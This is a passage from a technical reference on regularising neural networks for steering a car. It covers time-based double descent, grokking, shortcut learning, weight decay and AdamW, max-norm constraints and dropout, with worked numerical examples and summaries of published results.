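S is the error from leaving the real pattern in that direction unlearned, and N is the error that noise adds once training has finished. As training continues, the first term falls and the second rises, so the error in each direction follows its own U-shaped curve, which reaches its lowest point later where ηc is smaller. The sum of two such curves can have two dips.

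Take the two curvatures from before, 1 and 0.01, with η = 0.1, and let S = 1 and N = 0.5 for both.

| Step | Fast direction | Slow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 1,100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| End of training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The total error reaches its first low at step 11, rises until about step 40, and doesn't drop below that low until about step 108. A patience of 50 steps would end the run before then and return the weights from step 11, with an error of 1.31, although the error would later have fallen to 0.83. Stopping early is still right in this example, but at around step 1,100, after which the error rises again.

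Heckel and Yilmaz adjust the learning rates so that the dips coincide. If the slow direction's learning rate is made 100 times as large, both curves reach their lowest point at step 11 and the total is about 0.67, lower than either dip in the table. They found the same mechanism in a five-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, where the early layers learned faster than the final one. Adjusting the learning rates layer by layer removed the double descent and lowered the error at the best stopping point.

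*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives a rival account, in which longer training is one of several ways to raise a network's effective capacity, so a long run passes through the same peak in test error as a series of increasingly large networks. The width threshold in the 2022 experiments fits that view. Heckel and Yilmaz object that models with fewer weights than examples can also show the pattern over time. They also found that the variance between networks trained on different samples, one component of the error, kept growing during training, whereas under the capacity account it should fall again. Their evidence seems stronger for the time-based version of double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates the size-based version in a linear model and traces it back decades, so that version isn't peculiar to deep networks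 either.

Under either account, training for a long time and then choosing a checkpoint will find the second dip if there is one. It is less clear how often a second dip appears with ordinary driving data, because these experiments deliberately corrupted 15% or 20% of the labels, and a wrong class label is a much cruder error than turning the wheel slightly late.

### When generalisation arrives late

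Grokking is a more extreme departure from the pattern of learning broad trends first. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small data sets generated by algorithms. In some runs, the network fitted its training examples while doing no better than chance on held-out ones, then reached perfect accuracy on the held-out examples long after it had overfitted. Smaller data sets required more training before this happened. A patience rule would have ended such a run while held-out accuracy was still at chance.

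Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the size of the weights. Plotted against the overall size of the weights, training loss is typically L-shaped, staying low above a certain size, while test loss is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data almost at once, but it generalises only when its weights have slowly shrunk into that range. Liu et al. used this explanation to produce grokking in image, language and molecule tasks, where it doesn't normally appear, and to remove it from the algorithmic tasks where it does.

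Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and other models that aren't neural networks. They also induced it in algorithmic tasks by adding inputs that carried spurious information. These results fit the derivation. Gradient descent learns high-curvature directions first, but the general rule may lie in directions that it learns slowly, in which case generalisation comes late.

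Early stopping probably does little harm to lane-keeping, because steering varies smoothly with the car's position and even a half-trained network learns much of that relationship. It seems more likely to stop a network before it learns rules that depend on a small detail, such as which of two traffic lights applies to the car's lane.

### What comes first may be a shortcut

The broad trends a network learns first can include shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. In the one-layer linear model, learning speed depends on how much an input varies. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts that linear networks with several layers first learn the patterns in which input and answer vary together most strongly, and learn noise late. A network therefore first learns whatever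 varies strongly in the training data and goes consistently with the recorded action, and a shortcut can meet both conditions.

Suppose a linear model steers by the position of a line of trees beside the road, which varies with a spread of 1, and the position of faint lane markings, which varies with a spread of 0.1. The correct steering is ten times the lane-marking measurement, but in every recording the trees follow the road exactly, so the tree measurement predicts the steering just as well. Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input, so if both weights start at zero, the weight on the trees is always ten times the weight on the markings. The tree measurement also varies ten times as much, so it supplies 99% of the steering no matter when training stops. The error on validation frames from the same roads falls to zero, but on a road where the tree measurement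 reads zero, the car steers 1% as much as it should.

Adding recordings in which the two cues differ helps, but slowly. If the tree line departs from the road's course by a random amount with a spread of 0.1, the best weights give the trees no influence on steering. But the loss has a curvature of only about 0.0001 along the direction in weight space that separates the two cues. After 50 steps with η = 0.1, validation error has fallen from 1 to about 0.01, and the trees still supply about 99% of the steering. Training would need roughly 100,000 steps to make 63% of the correction. A stopping rule that counts very small improvements as no improvement would end the run long before then and return a model that still steers by the trees.

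## Limits and penalties on the weights

Early stopping keeps weights small because weights that start near zero have little time to grow. Engineers can also control the size of the weights directly. A penalty or a decay step shrinks every weight slightly at each update, while a max-norm constraint shrinks a unit's incoming weights only when their norm exceeds a limit.

### A penalty on squared weights

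The usual penalty adds half the sum of the squared weights, times a strength λ, to the loss:

L(w) + ½λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

The slope of the penalty for a single weight is λw, so a step of gradient descent becomes

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η · ∂L/∂w

Each training step multiplies the weight by a number slightly below one, hence the name "weight decay", and then moves it against the slope of the original loss. A weight that does not affect that loss shrinks exponentially towards zero.

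Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that weight decay has two benefits in a linear network. When many different weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, even a tiny penalty selects the shortest, which is the best choice on average. When the training answers contain noise, the penalty also stops the network from fitting some of that noise. The best penalty strength is then the variance of the noise divided by the average squared size of the true weights. They also tested a nonlinear network with about 8,400 weights on NetTalk, a task of pronouncing English words. The penalty clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 new words, and the share of wrong sounds fell by less.

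The quadratic fitted to three recorded frames at the start of this reference had a training error of 0 and a test error of 0.0081. With half the mean squared error as the loss, adding a penalty with λ = 0.07 on the coefficients of x and x² changes the fitted curve from 0.1 − 0.6x − 0.1x² to 0.084 − 0.543x − 0.076x². Training error rises to 0.0023 and test error falls to 0.0047. Averaged over all eight combinations of slips, test error falls less, from 0.0072 to 0.0064, which is about the best result possible with any λ. The straight line still does better, at 0.0046, because the penalty shrinks the slope the car needs along with the unnecessary bend.

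### Why small weights make the output less sensitive

A unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the inputs change by a vector Δx, the sum changes by w · Δx, where w is the vector of weights. The size of this change is at most the length of w times the length of Δx. Incoming weights of (3, 4) have a length of √(9 + 16) = 5, so an input change of length 0.1 moves the sum by at most 0.5. Weights of (2.4, 3.2) have a length of 4, so the same input change moves the sum by at most 0.4. Reed and Marks (1999) write in *Neural Smithing* that large weights also tend to produce sharp transitions in whole networks.

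The effect compounds across layers. If an engineer cuts all the weights by 20% in each of ten successive layers, the product of the layers' bounds falls by about 89%. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) cites theoretical work in which an upper bound on this constant is among the dominant terms limiting the gap between training and test error. It also trains networks with a direct limit on that bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, lists constraints and penalties on the weights as one of five families of methods for controlling the constant.

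Lower sensitivity also explains the higher training error. Between offsets 0 and 1 the recorded steering drops by 0.7, but the penalised curve drops by only 0.62, so it can't match both frames. The penalty moves the best weights away from the training minimum, as the earlier formula showed for a single weight. Princeton University's lecture slides derive the same result for many weights. As with early stopping, the penalty helps if the abrupt change in the recording was a mistake and does harm if it was a response to a real cue.

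### Decoupled weight decay

Many networks train with Adam, a form of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

w ← w − η · m / √v

where m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square. If the loss includes the squared-weight penalty, the gradient includes λw, and Adam divides that part by √v too. Weights with large gradients then shrink less than others. AdamW removes the penalty from the loss and shrinks the weights separately:

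w ← w − η · m / √v − ηλw

Suppose the weights are (3, 4), with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, and √v is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The penalty inside Adam reduces the first weight by 0.0003 (0.01%) and the second by 0.04 (1%). The decay step in AdamW reduces each by 0.1%, which gives (2.997, 3.996) before the gradient part of the update.

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced this change. It showed that the penalty and the decay step are equivalent in plain gradient descent, after adjusting λ for the learning rate, but that no single penalty strength reproduces the decay step in Adam. In their image classification experiments, AdamW's test error was about 15% lower, in relative terms, than that of Adam with a penalty. The best decay strength also depended much less on the learning rate, so engineers could tune the two more independently.

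Weight-decay settings from Loshchilov and Hutter's paper don't transfer directly to *AdamW* in the software library PyTorch. Loshchilov and Hutter multiply the weights by 1 − λ at each step, while PyTorch multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay strength and η is the learning rate. At PyTorch's default learning rate of 0.001, a strength of 0.0001 in the paper corresponds to 0.1 in PyTorch. PyTorch's default strength is 0.01, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for large language models.

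### The max-norm constraint

A max-norm constraint sets an upper limit c on the length of the weight vector entering each unit. After every update, the computer checks the length and applies

w ← w · c / ‖w‖ if ‖w‖ > c

and otherwise leaves the weights alone. The table compares a limit of 4 with one decay step at a learning rate of 0.1 and a strength of 0.01, ignoring the gradient of the loss.

| Incoming weights | Length | After the limit | After one decay step |
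|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (2.4, 3.2) | (2.997, 3.996) |
| (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | (1.7982, 2.3976) |

Decay alone would need about 223 steps to shrink the first vector to length 4, and would then keep shrinking it. The constraint, by contrast, lets weights below the limit take whatever values fit the data best.

In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) chose a constraint over a penalty because it stops weights from growing very large, however big a single update is. If one large update moves the weights to (30, 40), a limit of 4 on their length immediately brings them back to (2.4, 3.2). Weight decay with a learning rate of 10 and a strength of 0.01 removes 10% of the length per step, so it would need about 24 steps to shrink them as much, and any of those steps could bring another jump. With the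 constraint, training could begin with a very high learning rate that fell over time. They argued that this searches the possible weights far more thoroughly than taking small steps from small weights.

Their networks for recognising handwritten digits started at a learning rate of 10, before an adjustment for momentum (a running average of past steps). The rate fell by 0.2% after each of 3,000 epochs, to about 0.025. The networks used no weight decay. A maximum squared length of 15, or a length of about 3.87, worked best in cross-validation. Under that limit, weights of (3, 4), which have a length of 5, would be scaled down to roughly (2.32, 3.10).

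*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) reports that the constraint usually helps even without dropout, and that adding it to a dropout network cut the error on digits from 1.25% to 1.06%. The paper suggests the high learning rate as a possible reason. Lower sensitivity seems less likely to be the reason, because a limit on each unit's weights guarantees little about the sensitivity of a whole layer. In a layer of 800 units, each with a weight vector of squared length 15, the weighted sums can still change by up to √(800 × 15), or about 110, times as much as the inputs.

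### When scaling the weights changes nothing

The sensitivity argument does not hold in networks with normalisation layers. Batch normalisation takes a unit's weighted sum, subtracts its mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. If the weights shrink from (3, 4) to (2.4, 3.2), the deviation from the mean and the standard deviation both shrink by 20%, so the result does not change. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) shows that this also holds for layer normalisation, provided that all the weights in the layer shrink by the same factor.

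The size of the weights still affects the speed of learning. The effective learning rate measures how far a step turns the weight vector. In plain gradient descent it is η/‖w‖², because multiplying the weights by α divides the gradient by α. With η = 0.1, shrinking the weight vector from length 5 to length 4 raises the effective rate from 0.004 to 0.00625, an increase of 56%. For Adam the effective rate is η/‖w‖, so the same change raises it by 25%.

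Without weight decay, random variation in the gradients keeps lengthening the weights, and the effective learning rate drifts towards zero. Decay shrinks the weights, so their length settles where the shrinkage balances the growth. For plain gradient descent, van Laarhoven calculates that this length is proportional to (η/λ)^¼, which makes the effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ). (The paper prints √(η/λ), but dividing η by the squared length gives √(ηλ).) In his experiments on CIFAR-10, doubling λ roughly halved the best learning rate for gradient descent, as √(ηλ) implies. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every update, λ had almost no effect on test error unless it was very large.

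By the same reasoning, a max-norm limit on batch-normalised units can't make them less sensitive, but it keeps the effective learning rate from falling below η/c². In an output layer with no normalisation after it, the size of the weights still sets the size of the output. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), which links decay in normalised layers to sudden spikes in the loss, found that decay shrank one network's two normalised layers far more than its unnormalised output layer. This makes sense, since shrinking normalised weights leaves the training loss unchanged.

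### What decay does in larger networks

Before 2025, researchers had begun to doubt that weight decay works mainly by keeping functions simple. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, found that its effect depended on the training algorithm and the architecture. In some cases it raised the effective learning rate, and in others it approximately limited how sensitive outputs were to inputs.

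In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18, an image network, on subsets of between 10,000 and 5 million images, with the same number of updates for each. When the subset was small and the network saw it many times, training error still reached zero with weight decay, but test error was lower than without it. Runs with the same decay but different initial learning rates finished with the same training loss and weight length, yet their test errors differed, so the final weight length can't fully explain test error.

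In their explanation, once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights always lower the cross-entropy loss further. Decay blocks that growth, so the loss stays above zero and the gradients keep varying from batch to batch. At a high learning rate, this variation appears to push the network towards settings where small changes in the weights affect the output less. They present this as a conjecture supported by experiments. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, test error depended mainly on the product ηλ and was lowest at about 0.005. A network that minimises squared steering error usually has its lowest training loss at finite weights, so it is unclear how much of this explanation applies to driving.

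Weight decay can even lower training loss. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million weights on web text, with little or no repetition, and found a lower final training loss with decay strengths of 0.1 and 0.3 than with none. The gap between training and held-out loss was close to zero even without decay, so there was almost no overfitting to prevent. A run without decay reproduced the loss curve when its learning rate was adjusted to match the effective rate of the run with decay. This worked only with 32-bit arithmetic, because in a common 16-bit format, runs without decay could break down partway through.

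Their abstract says that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", while their conclusion says "seldom". The weaker claim is easier to defend, because they ran no truly large experiments and *Pre-training under infinite compute* later found that a much stronger decay than usual helped when a language model was trained repeatedly on limited data.

Later work has mostly developed the effective-learning-rate account. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes weight decay as balancing how fast different layers learn. This balance follows from van Laarhoven's argument that, in plain gradient descent, a normalised layer's weights stop growing when the ratio of gradient length to weight length is about √(2λ/η), which does not depend on the layer. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows that all normalised layers approach the same ratio, so one learning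 rate can work for all of them.

*Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) compares weight decay with weight normalisation, a newer alternative for language models. When the learning rate fell gradually over the whole run, weight normalisation had a higher loss than decay at first but a lower loss by the end. Its loss stayed higher throughout, and was substantially higher at the end, when the rate was constant for most of the run and fell only at the end. The results of such comparisons may therefore depend on the learning-rate schedule as much as on the methods being compared.

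### Small weights on unfamiliar inputs

Where small weights do limit sensitivity, they help close to a recorded frame, because the output can't move far from one that was roughly right. The output can still be wrong if the right action changes sharply after a small change in the image, and far from every recorded frame the limit allows a wide range of outputs. Krogh and Hertz acknowledged that, for nonlinear networks, nobody can prove in general that the smallest weights that fit the data are the best choice, although they thought it sensible to prefer them.

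A penalty can also push the model towards a shortcut. In the earlier example of steering by a line of trees or by faint lane markings, the shortest weight vector that fits the recordings takes 99% of the steering from the trees. Gradient descent reaches those weights when it starts from zero, and a small penalty pulls the model towards them from any starting point. A max-norm limit of 4 excludes the correct weights, because they put 10 on the markings. Any weights that fit the recordings within that limit take at most about 40% of the steering from the markings.

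If an engineer rescaled the two measurements so that they varied equally, the penalty would divide the steering equally between them. This matches the observation in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) that weight decay tends to spread weight evenly over more features. On a road where the tree measurement is zero, the car would still steer only half as much as it should.

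## Dropout and co-adapted units

Dropout limits how much a network's units can depend on each other. At each training step, it sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero, so the rest of the network has to predict the answer without them. Hinton and colleagues introduced the method in 2012 to prevent co-adaptation, a state in which a unit is useful only in combination with particular other units. In a driving network, one unit might push the steering much too far left in response to a kerb, while a second unit cancels the excess. Together they fit the recorded frames, but the car swerves in a new frame where only one of them responds.

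### Training and use

Let p be the keep probability, meaning the chance that a unit stays on. For each training frame, the computer does the following:

1. For every unit in the layers with dropout, draw a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, independently of the other units.
2. Multiply each unit's output by its draw, which leaves a thinned network, and compute the loss.
3. Run backpropagation through the same thinned network. The weights on a dropped unit's connections get a gradient of zero.
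4. Average the gradients over the batch and update the weights.

Training drops a new random set of units for the next frame. When the network is in use, all the units stay on, so with p = 0.5 about twice as many are active as during training. Hinton and colleagues compensated by halving the weights leading out of the hidden units. In general, these weights are multiplied by p. For example, with p = 0.5, a unit with an output of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes either 6 or 0 during training, which averages 3. In use, the weight is reduced to 1.5, so the unit also contributes 3.

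The second version divides the kept outputs by p during training and leaves the weights unchanged afterwards. During training, the same unit then contributes 12 when kept and 0 when dropped, and in use it contributes 6. Srivastava and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent once the learning rate and starting weights are scaled to match. The calculations below use the second version.

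In 2012, the probability p of keeping a unit was usually 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs. Many later papers give the drop rate, 1 − p, instead, so "dropout of 0.1" means that 90% of units stay on. Training typically takes two to three times as long with dropout, because each frame trains a different thinned network and the gradients are noisy. Srivastava and colleagues also advise using larger layers, with at least n/p units if n units are best without dropout.

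### Averaging over thinned networks

If n units can drop out, there are 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, all sharing the same weights. One interpretation of dropout is that it trains all of them and that the full network approximates their average prediction. But Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) point out in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* that most of these thinned networks never receive a training step.

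The full network gives the exact average of the thinned networks' predictions when the dropped units feed directly into a linear output, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Its squared error is then never higher than their average squared error. For a classifier with one hidden layer, p = 0.5 and a softmax output, which converts sums into probabilities, the full network gives the geometric mean of the thinned networks' predictions, rescaled to add up to one. This is because a geometric mean averages logarithms, and the logarithms of softmax probabilities are linear in the sums, apart from a term common to all classes.

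With more nonlinear layers, the result is only approximate. Warde-Farley and colleagues checked the approximation on networks with two hidden layers of ten units each, small enough to run all 2²⁰ (about a million) thinned versions. They trained 50 such networks on each of seven two-class problems. The full network's error did not differ significantly from that of the exact geometric mean on any of the problems.

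### The linear case

Take a model that adds up inputs xᵢ times weights wᵢ, with dropout on the inputs and a target t. During training its output is

Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ rᵢ / p

where each rᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Since rᵢ / p averages 1, the mean output is the ordinary output Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ. The variance of rᵢ / p is p(1 − p) / p² = (1 − p) / p, and the draws are independent, so the variance of the output is (1 − p) / p times the sum of wᵢ² xᵢ². An expected squared error is the squared error of the mean plus the variance:

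E[(t − output)²] = (t − Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ)² + ((1 − p) / p) Σᵢ wᵢ² xᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary error and the second is the cost that dropout adds.

Now suppose there are two inputs, both equal to 1, the target is 1 and p = 0.5, so (1 − p) / p = 1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the target exactly when both inputs are present. The middle columns show the output for each of the four equally likely draws.

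| Weights | Both kept | First only | Second only | Neither | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (5, −4) | 2 | 10 | −8 | 0 | 41 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

The weights (5, −4) are co-adapted, since each is badly wrong without the other. They also make the output sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the second input falls from 1 to 0.9, the output rises from 1 to 1.4, while with weights (0.5, 0.5) it falls only to 0.95. Dropout adds a penalty of 41 for the co-adapted pair and 0.5 for the even split.

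The pair (1/3, 1/3) has the lowest average error, but with both inputs present and dropout off, it returns 2/3, a squared error of 1/9. The other three pairs all have an ordinary training error of 0, so dropout has raised the training error while making the weights depend less on each other.

Something similar happens in larger networks. In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, researchers applied dropout to hidden nodes while training networks with many redundant nodes, and the weights of the redundant nodes became almost perfectly correlated (R = 0.99).

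### Results from 2012 and 2014

Hinton and colleagues first tested dropout on the MNIST digits, using 10,000 test images. The best published result for a standard network, without extra training images or other aids, was 160 errors. Dropping half the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and dropping 20% of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. These networks also had max-norm limits, so the whole improvement can't be credited to dropout alone. A cleaner comparison comes from networks that had already learned features from unlabelled digits and were then fine-tuned with no weight limit. Five networks fine-tuned in the standard way made 88 to 103 errors each, and five fine-tuned with dropout made 77 to 83.

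In speech recognition, dropout lowered the error rate of a pretrained four-layer network from 22.7% to 19.7%. On ImageNet, error fell from 48.6% to 42.4%, compared with a previous record of 45.7%. The main text presents the ImageNet result as a comparison of one network with and without dropout. But according to an appendix, the version without dropout lacked two large, fully connected layers, because they overfitted badly when trained without dropout. If the appendix is right, the 6.2-point drop in error combines the effect of dropout with that of the extra layers it made usable.

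They also compared pictures of 100 first-layer features from each of two digit networks. The features learned with dropout looked like pen strokes, while those learned without it were hard to interpret. Srivastava and colleagues found the same contrast in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. They concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptation and that this is probably the main reason it lowers error. The pictures are weak evidence for the second claim, because the autoencoders trained with and without dropout had similar reconstruction errors on test images.

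In the 2014 experiments, Srivastava and colleagues also showed how dropout's benefit depends on the amount of data, by training the same network on between 100 and 50,000 images of digits. With 100 or 500 images, dropout didn't help, because the network could memorise them despite the noise. With more images the gain grew, then shrank again once there were enough to make overfitting a minor problem. On a genetics task with 2,932 training examples, where higher scores are better, dropout scored 567 bits and a network trained with early stopping scored 440. A Bayesian neural network, which averages over many settings of the weights according to how plausible they are, scored 623.

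Another experiment on digits helps to separate dropout from max-norm, using the same layer sizes throughout and settings tuned on validation images.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Squared-weight penalty | 1.62% |
| Max-norm | 1.35% |
| Dropout and squared-weight penalty | 1.25% |
| Dropout and max-norm | 1.05% |

Adding dropout lowered the error by 0.37 points with the penalty and by 0.30 points with max-norm. Replacing the penalty with max-norm lowered the error by 0.27 points without dropout and by 0.20 points with dropout. Max-norm therefore accounts for a large part of the combined gain.

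Driving networks that take in camera images usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. These layers overfit less because they have fewer weights, and in 2012 Hinton and colleagues judged dropout far less useful there. But Srivastava and colleagues later found that, on photographs of house numbers, dropout in the fully connected layers alone cut the error from 3.95% to 3.02%, and dropout in every layer cut it to 2.55%. They kept 90% of the inputs and 75% or 50% of the units in each convolutional layer. They suggest that dropout in the early layers helps by feeding noisy inputs to the later ones.

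### Is it just an adaptive weight penalty?

In the linear case, dropout adds a penalty like weight decay, except that each squared weight is multiplied by its squared input. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) show in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that for linear regression, dropout is exactly a squared-weight penalty applied after the inputs are put on a common scale.

This changes which weights shrink. In the earlier comparison, a penalty of 0.2 left 83% of a weight with curvature 1 but only 4.8% of one with curvature 0.01. If the inputs are uncorrelated, dropout multiplies every weight by p, so with p = 0.5 both keep 50%. Dropout is much more selective when inputs are correlated. For two inputs with the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, dropout at p = 0.5 keeps about 66% of the weights' common part and only 9% of the difference between them. The weights (5, −4), for example,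 have a common part of 0.5 and a difference of 9, most of which dropout removes. In a linear model, then, preventing co-adaptation and penalising weights adaptively are two descriptions of the same effect.

Sometimes the car needs the difference between two inputs. In the earlier example where the line of trees departed slightly from the road's course, the best weights used only the lane markings. With dropout on both inputs at p = 0.5, the trees still supply about half of the steering no matter how long training lasts, compared with the 99% that remained after 50 steps of plain gradient descent.

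For logistic regression, which predicts the probability q that an example belongs to one of two classes, Wager and colleagues derive an approximate cost for each weight on each example:

½ ((1 − p) / p) · q(1 − q) · x² w²

Dropout's penalty on a weight is zero when its input is zero and small when the prediction is confident. A rare but informative input can therefore keep a large weight with little penalty. A simulation tested this with 50 useful inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. Models were trained on 75 examples at a time, and the results were averaged over 100 runs. On test examples with an active useful input, models trained with dropout were 73% accurate, compared with 66% for those trained with an ordinary squared-weight penalty. Across all test examples, the figures were 55% and 53%.

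A footnote in the same paper complicates the co-adaptation account. Strictly, dropout favours rare inputs that are positively co-adapted with others, so that together they give confident predictions. For a steering output with squared loss, the dropout penalty has no factor q(1 − q), so confident predictions do not reduce it. The reduction could matter for outputs that choose between actions, such as stopping or going.

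The comparison with weight penalties no longer holds in deeper networks. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, show that the penalty added by dropout can grow exponentially with depth in cases where the weight-decay penalty grows only linearly. Dropout's penalty can also depend on the training labels and can be negative. Doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next leaves dropout's penalty unchanged but generally changes weight decay's.

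Helmbold and Long also found that dropout can produce negative weights when the correct answer is the sum of the inputs. They regard this as a form of co-adaptation, which means dropout doesn't always prevent co-adaptation. Other theoretical work has looked for more general penalties that match dropout. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) reviews results for networks with one hidden layer, where averaging out the dropout noise gives a penalty on the sum of a matrix's singular values. This penalty favours networks that use few independent combinations of their inputs. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) concludes that dropout's effect depends on Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine each weight.

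### Is it model averaging?

Averaging many separately trained networks usually reduces error, but dropout seems to do more than achieve this effect with less computation. Its thinned networks share weights, and this sharing seems to matter a great deal. Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 separate networks to classify digits, each with a resampled training set and a random selection of units switched off permanently. The average of all 360 had a test error of 1.66%, while a single dropout network had 1.06%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the settings for dropout, and 360 is tiny next to the number of thinned networks in a dropout network.

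Their other test kept the random switching but changed the loss. Ordinary dropout trains each thinned network to predict the answer by itself. Their altered version, dropout boosting, measured the loss on the combined prediction of all the thinned networks, although each step still updated only one of them. Across 50 matched pairs of networks, dropout boosting did no better than plain gradient descent, while ordinary dropout consistently did better.

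In the two-input example, the average output of the four thinned versions of (5, −4) is exactly 1, so a loss on the average adds no penalty to that pair. Dropout adds a penalty of 41 because training computes the loss on each version separately. Random noise alone can't explain the benefit, and the averaging account omits the most important part, which is that each unit has to be useful alongside many different sets of other units. This is close to the original explanation, although Warde-Farley and colleagues leave open how much the large number of thinned networks also contributes.

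More recent theory also supports part of the co-adaptation account. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) derived equations for how two-layer networks train and found that dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden units. It also reduces the effect of noisy labels, and the best drop rate rises with the amount of noise.

### Underfitting

Dropping too many units leaves too little of the network to learn the task. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the factor (1 − p) / p rises from 1 to 9, and the best output in the two-input example falls from 0.67 to 0.18, although the target is still 1.

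Srivastava and colleagues varied p, the probability of keeping a unit, in a digit-recognition network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units each. Test error was roughly flat between p = 0.4 and p = 0.8. At p = 0.1 it was 2.7%, and training error was also high. When they enlarged the layers so that the same number of units stayed on at every value of p, test error at p = 0.1 fell to 1.7%.

Even light dropout can be too much for a small network with plenty of data. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained ViT-T, a small image transformer, on ImageNet. A drop rate of 0.1 lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 67.9% and raised its training loss from 3.44 to 3.89. They also found that the best drop rate fell as the data grew or the model shrank, in some cases to zero.

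### Conflict with batch normalisation

During training, batch normalisation keeps a running average of the batch variances, which it uses once the network is trained. If dropout comes before it, that average includes the variance added by dropout noise. Dropout is then turned off, but batch normalisation still normalises with the larger variance.

*Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (2018) shows that, during training, dropout raises the variance of an input with mean c and variance v to (c² + v) / p − c², where p is the probability of keeping a unit. With c = 1, v = 1 and p = 0.5, the variance is 3 during training and 1 in use. Batch normalisation still scales by the training variance, so in use the normalised values have a standard deviation of about 0.58 instead of 1. Later layers were trained on the wider spread, and the paper finds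 that the mismatch can grow from one normalisation layer to the next.

In *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) corrected the variances stored for batch normalization by running data through the trained network with dropout off. This gave the best results at the time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without added or altered training images.

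### Biased steering

A classifier's answer is often unaffected if all its scores shrink together, because the highest score stays highest. But a steering network that outputs two-thirds of the correct angle is wrong, and dropout causes this error in the two-input example. The error is smaller when many units carry the same information. At p = 0.5, the output is 0.91 of the correct value with ten identical inputs and 0.99 with a hundred.

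A second bias comes from nonlinear units, and redundancy doesn't necessarily reduce it. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, dropout can change the variance of a unit's input without changing its average. In rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, that change in variance also changes the average output. If a unit's input is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, its average output is about 0.40. When the incoming signals average zero, dropout at p = 0.5 raises the standard deviation to about 1.41 and the average output to 0.56. When dropout is turned off after training, the average falls back to 0.40, but the later layers have adapted to 0.56.

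Helmbold and Long give an example with two inputs, 1 and −1, two rectified hidden units, and all weights equal to 1. Without dropout, the inputs cancel and the output is 0. With dropout on both the inputs and the hidden units at p = 0.5, the output is 8 in one case out of 16, 4 in two cases and 0 in the other 13, which averages 1. If the target is 8, the full network has a squared error of 64, while the thinned networks have an average squared error of 54. The rule that the full network is never worse than the average thinned one therefore fails when a nonlinear layer lies between the dropped units and the output.

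The size of this bias depends on the steering network's layers, so an engineer has to measure it, for example by comparing average predicted and recorded steering on validation frames with dropout off. In closed-loop driving, even a small constant error shifts the position where the car settles. If the correct steering is −0.5 times the lateral offset, a constant error of 0.05 shifts that position by 0.1 metres. Errors on left and right curves can also have opposite signs and cancel in the overall average, so it makes sense to check the two kinds of curve separately.

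### Large models trained on each example once

Dropout rates have fallen since 2012. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, dropped 10% of units, and descriptions of more recent open models such as LLaMA don't mention dropout. The usual explanation is that large language models train on most of their text only once and so hardly overfit, but until recently few researchers had tested this directly.

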